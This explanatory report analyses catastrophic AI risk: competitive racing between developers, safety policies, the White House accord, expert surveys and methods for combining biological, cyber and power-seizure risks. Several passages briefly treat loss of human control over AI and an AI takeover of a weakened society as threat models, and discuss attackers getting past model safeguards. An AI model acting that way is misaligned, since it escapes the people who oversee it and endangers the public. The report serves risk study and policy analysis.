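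A race can become less dangerous when the weaker side catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. The weaker state waits if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. If they are very hostile and it is fairly close behind, it risks using an unsafe version, and the danger to both states then falls if it catches up. Export controls could therefore leave China just far enough behind to take that risk if relations were bad enough.

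In the same model, states may use a technology more recklessly because it is safer, an effect called risk compensation. Under some conditions, this cancels the benefit of safety research or even reverses it.

### When self-interest is enough to slow down

Models of a single race leave out that companies compete for years and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the model predicts only racing. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable.

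The risk of disaster has to be quite high before two competing firms would together gain from slowing to the pace of safety research. Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and slowing down would halve that growth. If the danger from racing were constant, the firms would together gain from slowing down only if the disaster rate exceeded about 10% a year. This calculation includes the firms' own lost profits but not other people's deaths. An AI-assisted pandemic might not end the developer's profits, so the motive to slow down is probably weaker for misuse than for a disaster that would destroy the company.

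Information helps sustain pacing in this model, because a firm that can see its rival cheating can respond. The longer firms can hide their internal models, the bigger the lead they can build before anyone notices, and the harder pacing is to sustain. Greater openness may therefore worsen a single decisive race but help companies keep an agreement over several years.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not affect when each country chooses to act, because the country would suffer whoever caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is less pessimistic and argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement depends largely on whether a country believes its own restraint would lower the risk, since holding back gains it nothing if its rival would cause the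 same disaster anyway.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. In the earlier example of two AI companies, each got 50 if both were careful and 40 if both rushed, while a company that rushed alone got 75 and left its careful rival with 15. Cooperation is more likely if the companies trust each other, if the payoff is higher when both are careful (50) or for being careful alone (15), or if the payoff is lower for rushing alone (75) or when both rush (40). For example, if liability cut the payoff for rushing alone from 75 to 45, a company with a careful rival would do best by being careful too. But it would still rush if it expected its rival to, so the outcome would depend on whether the companies trusted each other.

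### Indicators of racing intensity

The models give reason to measure how close the rivals are, how fast they move and how much care they take, but no single figure covers all three.

| Indicator | Recent evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the first developer over the second | OpenAI used about 10% more computing power than Google DeepMind in December 2025 | Closeness |
| US lead over China | About 3 months over the best Chinese open-weight model, or 6 to 7 months in hacking | Closeness |
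| Time between models | About 2 months between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Speed |
| Spending | Nearly $10 billion on computing by Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold each year | Speed |
| Time spent on testing | No consistent public figures | Care |
| Changes to safety commitments | Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 | Care, on paper |

The leading companies are close enough that their order is uncertain, since the ranges for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's computing power overlap. The gap between the United States and China depends on the measure. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but Chinese companies own a small fraction as much computing power as American companies.

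The time between major training runs is more informative than the time between model releases, because companies sell several product lines and give minor updates new model names. The forum writer gw estimates in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart.

Revenue also affects the pressure to race, because it is part of what the winner gets. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. But a monopolist with revenue growing this fast would also spend heavily on new models, so spending and revenue don't prove that companies are spending because of their rivals.

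### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

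Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies tune their models more to benchmarks.

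The twofold figure is therefore uncertain. It applies to tasks with clear answers and may not hold for messier work. In three of its four measures, Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration, around the time that models that reason at length before answering arrived.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That leaves only about a fifth for everything else, including any increase in pressure from rivals. Competition may have made Anthropic adopt AI tools sooner, but a company without rivals would also have sped up once it had them.

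Faster progress can weaken oversight even if nobody becomes less careful. At 1.9 times the old pace, as much progress happens during an eleven-week assessment as used to happen in 21 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on the same day in November, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out sixteen weeks after the July date, and by then Anthropic had introduced Claude Opus 5.5.

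METR's assessment also provides direct evidence that competition reduces openness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that rivals could use it to speed up their own work. This may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the whole field. But outsiders can't check the redacted evidence.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

A company that wants to limit its speed, or prove to rivals that it has done so, needs a measure of progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one based on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, called pretraining (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

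loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = exp(loss)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage, and that companies could use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help its competitors, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent openness.

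In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and 14% a year later.

gw thinks there is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If all of that progress reached its models within six months, on top of six months of normal progress, the models would improve at five times the underlying rate even though research hadn't sped up at all. gw presents this as the explanation other theories have to beat, not as an established fact.

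In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

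Lorica also gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models alike. That is a serious weakness for preventing biological misuse, because o3 was the model that outscored top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this might explain why loss broke its earlier trend while two broader measures of capability did not. METR calls this a hypothesis.

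A shared limit on loss would also be hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI measured loss on its own private code and scores on different texts can't be compared directly. Companies would need a common text that none of them could use for training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, which is easier to defend than using it alone. A set of measures that included tests of dangerous abilities would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

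### Whether rivals make developers less careful

To test whether racing makes companies less careful, we would ideally compare how a company treated similar models before and after a rival caught up. This is difficult because models have become more dangerous while competition has grown. Companies may test more than they used to, but still less than they would without rivals.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but are much less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a race in pairs. In each round, players moved forward one step if they made the safe choice and 1.5 steps if they made the unsafe one. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

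The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, and players who were behind also tended to take more risks. This fits the theory that people respond to rivals more than to danger. But every player faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how careful they would have been without one. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk.

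Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Suppose testers have a 3% chance of finding a serious flaw each day. They would find it 84% of the time in 60 days and 26% of the time in ten. If they worked six times as productively, they could do as well in ten days as in 60. So we can't judge from the number of days alone whether testing got worse. Several safety researchers also left leading companies in 2024, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that they complained of commercial deadlines taking precedence over safety. They had seen the decisions from inside, though people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of employees.

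Companies' written policies show more directly that rivals matter to their safety decisions. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and that Google DeepMind says its measures would protect society only if others provided similar protection. OpenAI's 2025 policy goes further by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

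Such clauses could lower standards everywhere. Suppose five companies, ignoring one another, each chose a safety level at random between 0 and 100. Their levels would average 50, but the lowest of the five would, on average, be about 17. If every company then matched the least careful one, the average level would fall from 50 to about 17. The clause in OpenAI's policy is narrower than this and does not require the company to match its rivals.

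*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which shows that much stronger policies are possible.

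Anthropic's decision to drop its cyber category shows how hard it is to find the cause of a policy change. Its earlier policy said that AI able to greatly enhance destructive cyberattacks might pose serious risks, but that the company did not yet know what the threshold or the safeguards should be. Dropping the category ended a promise to decide these, but removed no safeguard already in force. Matching rivals can't explain the decision, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had cyber thresholds, but Anthropic might still have wanted more freedom to release models quickly.

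Two months later, the company withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, although its policy no longer had a cyber threshold. The company was therefore more careful in practice than its written policy required. This is encouraging, but a company can abandon a voluntary practice more easily than a published rule, and outsiders have no written commitment to hold it to.

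The quality of a company's own risk assessments is another sign of how careful it is. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and vaguely worded staff survey. Haste could explain this, but so could the difficulty of a new kind of assessment. Anthropic also let METR publish the criticism, which a company that cared only about speed would have little reason to do.

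Competition has not prevented companies from adopting common standards. Twelve companies published safety policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny compared with a leading company's revenue, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

There is good evidence that competition affects what AI companies publish and promise, but much weaker evidence that it has made their actual safeguards worse. None of this evidence shows how much competition changes the risk of a biological or cyber catastrophe.

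### The White House accord

The broadest common standard among US companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not address the speed of AI development.

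Rival companies have signed the same safety standard, which is evidence that competition doesn't always drive standards down. But it's too early to know whether the accord has changed what the companies do. Some had already adopted similar measures, so auditors would need records from before September to show a difference.

Gan uses an economic model to estimate what such an accord could achieve. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. Each gains from being first and bears only part of the risk it creates. In the main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if they race. The table shows how that chance changes under different policies.

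| Policy | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One company almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common limit binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The third row is closest to what audits might do. The companies respond to the extra safety by racing faster, another case of risk compensation, but the risk still falls by more than a quarter. But the accord doesn't require anything like a fivefold increase in safety research, so its effect in this model would probably be smaller.

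These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75% from another group's scenario and assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research. He then calculates how strong competition must be to produce that result, so the model can't show that competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to about 4%, and competition explains less of the difference. The finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common limit seems more reliable than any of the numbers, because the other companies can keep racing when one holds back.

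The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI. Companies in the model would also stop racing if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, since nobody could then get ahead. For misuse, this could do far more harm than good, because it would give the same knowledge to anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model without safeguards.

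## How the four factors combine

Adding up a separate estimate for each of the four factors would count some disasters twice. Biological and cyber threats are routes by which people could cause a catastrophe. The AI race only changes how dangerous those routes are. Concentrated control is itself a route, because it gives insiders a way to seize power, and it also changes how many outsiders could attempt biological or cyber attacks.

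### A model with three terms

A simple model avoids double counting by giving each route a term and leaving racing out of the sum:

yearly risk = biological + cyber + seizure

Each term multiplies three inputs:

attempts per year × share that get past safeguards × share that get past defences

Access to AI affects the number of attempts. Safeguards are the developer's own protections, and defences are everything outside the AI system, such as vaccines, software fixes and courts. Racing and concentration affect the risk only by changing these inputs. The numbers below are illustrative.

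| Route | Attempts per year | Share past safeguards | Share past defences | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Cyber | 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Seizure of power | 0.01 | 50% | 20% | 0.1% |

Now suppose that racing lets 75% of attempts past safeguards instead of 50%, and makes biological and cyber attempts 50% more common by spreading capable models faster. Suppose also that greater concentration halves the number of biological and cyber attempts, but doubles both the number of attempts to seize power and the share of them that get past defences.

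| Case | Biological | Cyber | Seizure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| More racing | 1.13% | 1.13% | 0.15% | 2.4% |
| More concentration | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.9% |
| Both | 0.56% | 0.56% | 0.60% | 1.7% |

Racing more than doubles the total risk, even though the model has no separate term for it. Alone, racing adds 1.3 percentage points and concentration subtracts 0.2, so adding both effects to the baseline would give 2.2%. The model gives 1.7% because concentration halves the number of attempts, which removes more risk when racing makes each attempt more dangerous.

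Concentration lowers the total risk slightly, but seizure of power grows from 9% of it to 44%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a lasting dictatorship would be than an epidemic, which we can't determine from the probabilities.

Adding the risks together also requires a common threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Righetti counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, the worm study counts attacks that cost at least $10 billion, and a coup might kill hardly anyone. Adding those estimates would give the chance of at least one of three very different disasters.

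### Five links between the factors

| Link | Direction | Input that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to safeguards | Weaker | More attempts get past safeguards |
| Racing to the spread of models | Faster | More biological and cyber attempts |
| Concentration to possible attackers | Fewer | Fewer biological and cyber attempts |
| Concentration to seizure or theft | Usually more likely | Weaker defences against a seizure, and a bigger prize for thieves |
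| An attack to emergency powers | More | Greater concentration afterwards |

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues named pressure from the AI race among the causes of the most severe risks. However, they were judging incentives, and there is little direct evidence that competition has weakened safeguards.

Racing could also spread dangerous models faster, because a developer that is behind can attract users by publishing its model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, finds large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. The least cautious developer can therefore determine what everyone has access to. Publishing weights also works against concentrated control, so the situation in the last row of the model's results might last only until open-weight models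 caught up.

Concentration reduces the risk of attacks by outsiders but raises the risk of abuse by insiders. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on ways AI could go badly wrong, opposes safety measures that reduce competition between AI companies or limit advanced AI to "the blessed few". It favours narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks. In the four-factor model, checking the identity of people who ask advanced questions about viruses could prevent many attempts at biological attacks without giving insiders a lead in everything else. If concentration led to the theft of an AI system, the thieves could misuse or sell it, which would raise the biological and cyber terms again.

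Even a small attack can change what governments do. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but according to West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, they greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to compulsory data collection, surveillance, export controls and limits on distributing models. Governments may gain similar powers without an attack. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, notes that a US federal bill on frontier AI contains a new emergency shutdown authority.

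Emergency powers could prevent a disaster, and using them is not a seizure of power. But a leader might use an emergency to escape the usual limits and then keep the new powers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major attack in a decade, and the chance of a seizure is 1% without an attack and 5% after one. The overall chance of a seizure is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. In this example, preventing attacks would reduce the chance of a seizure to 1%, so people who worry mainly about concentrated power also have reason to value prevention.

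Other conditions can enter the model in the same way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars other than direct conflicts between great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It concludes with moderate confidence that AI could contribute by helping groups plan attacks, and with low confidence that it could do so by helping them coordinate. It adds that the effect could be smaller than estimated or much larger, particularly for biological attacks.

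### What 272 experts estimated

The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers several of these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

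For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, a catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. Participants did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the average chance participants gave of a catastrophe within five years.

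| Risk | Without new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three risks is uncertain. They show only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, so they would not reveal a mistaken belief shared by the whole field.

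The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. The two risks started at similar levels, so the experts seem to think that power centralisation is harder to fix. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse. But the survey did not specify any measures, so participants may have imagined different ones.

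The categories don't match the four factors exactly. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons share a category, and power centralisation includes rising inequality as well as deliberate seizures of power.

People could easily misread the results. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions". Readers who stop there would not learn that $100 billion in losses would also count, even if nobody died, because the full definition comes further down.

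Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from this that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) with independent outcomes and 10% with outcomes that always happened together.

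### Why forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures

The survey's estimate of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 to 2,100 times as high as estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But the tournament used for this comparison set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, a tenth of the world's population, while the survey used 1 million.

That difference could explain the whole gap. Going from 1 million to 800 million deaths takes about 2.9 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase made a catastrophe four times rarer, the higher threshold would lower the probability about 60-fold, or about 2,100-fold if each made it 14 times rarer. Neither rate is implausible, though nobody knows the true one.

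The two groups also differed. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried.

The survey reported means, whereas the tournament reported medians, so a few very worried people could have raised the survey's figures a great deal.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is a newer survey that used the tournament's high threshold, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The table shows the median expert's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe of this size, made in May and June 2026.

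| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 0.08% figure is within the range from the earlier tournaments, and the 1% figure is about three times the top of that range. This suggests that the higher threshold accounts for much of the gap, since specialists also give low probabilities when asked about a tenth of humanity dying.

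Another forecast suggests that the threshold is only part of the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the difference may be that its participants could count damage to institutions and add up losses over five years, but they may also have been more worried.

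### How dependence changes the total

The chance that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose two events each have a 12% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4%, and the chance of at least one is 22.6%. If they are not independent, the chance of at least one can be anywhere from 12% to 24%.

| How the two risks are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
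|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 12% | 12% |
| Half the time that one happens, so does the other | 6% | 18% |
| They are independent | 1.4% | 22.6% |
| They never happen together | 0% | 24% |

In the survey, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" each had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe with pragmatic measures. Saeri and colleagues say that these categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in both. The combined chance is therefore probably well below the 22.6% that two independent risks of 12% would give.

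Risks can also be related because they share a cause. Rapid AI progress may be one such cause, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected it to increase several kinds of harm. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, they gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. However, these forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses, not on whether developers are racing.

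Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and each of two risks has a 20% chance with rapid progress and a 4% chance with slow progress. Each risk then has a 12% chance on average. If they are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 21.9%, slightly less than the 22.6% for two fully independent 12% risks. But the chance of both rises from 1.4% to 2.1%, an increase of almost half. A shared cause like this therefore matters much more to a government deciding whether it could handle two catastrophes at once than to someone who wants to know the chance of any catastrophe.

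### How uncertainty grows over several years

For biological attacks, uncertainty about the risk matters more than dependence. In Righetti's model, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1% if AI becomes a capable laboratory coach, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The table shows the equivalent five-year chances, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^5, where p is the annual chance.

| Annual chance | Chance within five years |
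|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 13% | 50% |

The average five-year chance is about 12.5%, higher than the middle value of 4.9%. This average uses a common rule of thumb for such ranges, which gives 63% of the weight to the middle value and 18.5% to each end. Most of the average comes from the small possibility that the annual risk is very high.

A combined estimate can't be more precise than its most uncertain large term. If the biological risk might be anywhere from 0.7% to 50%, changing the risk of a seizure of power from 0.1% to 0.5% makes little difference to the total. Narrowing the biological range would improve the combined estimate far more than a better estimate of the seizure risk would, although that estimate might still change decisions about concentrated control.

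### The polycrisis argument

The discussion so far has assumed that each disaster does the same damage whether or not another is under way. Bales argues that AI's harms could make one another worse, a situation called a polycrisis. He makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

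He thinks the harms could interact by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, while disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what is wrong. Rich people might be able to protect themselves and lose interest in solving the problem. Repeated emergencies could also exhaust institutions, just as the peaks of Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity.

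In the three-term model, a weaker response would let more attacks get past defences. Suppose 10% of biological attacks get past defences in normal times and 20% do during another crisis. If crises take up 5% of the time, the average is 10.5%, and the biological risk rises from 0.5% a year to only about 0.53%. If they take up half the time, the average is 15% and the risk rises to 0.75%. Interaction therefore adds much more risk when the other crisis is a lasting problem, such as distrust or unrest, than when it is a cyberattack that ends within weeks.

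The last step of the argument is weak because even if AI's harms make one another much worse, the result might not be an existential catastrophe, which Bales defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic overlapped and killed tens of millions of people, but most societies recovered. Something would have to make the damage permanent, and Bales suggests extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of control to competing AI systems, or an AI takeover of a society too weak to resist. He admits that any argument for this step is speculative.

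He also mostly leaves out interactions that reduce harm, because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. For example, he notes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His argument therefore supports his modest conclusion that the possibility deserves study, but it doesn't show whether interactions would raise or lower the total risk.

### Bayesian networks

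People are not very good at combining risks in their heads. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example from its 2022 tournament. The median biological risk expert gave a 1% chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, about 80 times the median superforecaster's 0.012%. But the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for several routes, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for these routes. The experts may also have had other routes in mind. Only seven of them answered the question about extinction.

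A Bayesian network makes such connections explicit. For instance, it could have arrows from racing to both weak safeguards and early publication of weights. Suppose racing is equally likely to be intense or mild. If it is intense, there is a 60% chance that safeguards are weak and a 70% chance that a developer publishes dangerous weights early. If it is mild, those chances are 20% and 30%. The chance of weak safeguards is initially 40%. Once a developer publishes dangerous weights early, the chance that racing is intense rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance of weak safeguards rises to 48%. A model that treated safeguards and publication as independent would leave the chance of weak safeguards at 40%.

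In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) illustrate the approach with phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. They divide the risk into measurable quantities, which can show how AI changes attacks in a way that testing the AI system alone can't. But phishing happens constantly, so there is far more evidence about it than about pandemics or coups.

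Large networks need many estimates. A yes-or-no quantity with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists this among the method's limits, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists. It compares the method with others that start from detailed scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each, and finds no consensus yet on the best way to model AI risk.

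The arrows in a Bayesian network also can't form a loop. An attack could lead to emergency powers, which could increase the concentration of control, which could change the chance of another attack. To include this feedback, analysts would need a separate copy of the network for each year, with arrows from one year to the next, and they would have to make even more estimates.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

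A network can include only the risks its builders have thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to address this by separating imagination from estimation. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and decision-makers combine the results before the process repeats.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This seems sensible, because a vivid story can make an event feel likely even though every added detail makes that exact story less likely. They expect the process to limit both excessive pessimism and complacency.

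A basic formula from insurance multiplies the average number of catastrophes by the average loss from each, much like the expected-harm formula. It assumes that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another or the loss it would cause. An attack that led to emergency powers would violate that assumption, so a scenario involving such an attack would have to include what happened afterwards.

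The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. It gives insurers an invented attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks how much they would lose. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should do the same for the most severe AI risks. In the Atlanta exercise, however, insurers estimate only the cost of an attack the government has described. Underwriters who also had to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe would have very few past cases to work from.

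### Nine predictions about the first attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what caused it. The paper focuses on mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments.

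*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) gives a threshold for a major attack that is close to SB 53's: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that such an attack would probably involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

That expectation would be hard to disprove. If terrorists used a closed model, people would probably conclude afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. Rating each model's safeguards before any attack would be a better test.

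Predictions of this kind are about how an attack will happen, so they can't supply the yearly probability that the three-term model needs, but they could show which inputs matter most. An attack with an open-weight model would be evidence that the spread of models is the bigger problem, while an attack with a closed model would suggest that weak safeguards are. Suppose two theories seem equally likely, and one gives an 80% chance that the first attack will involve an open-weight model while the other gives 40%. If the attack did involve one, the probability of the first theory would rise only from 50% to 67%. Smaller attacks could provide similar evidence sooner, if investigators published which model the attackers used and how they got past its safeguards.
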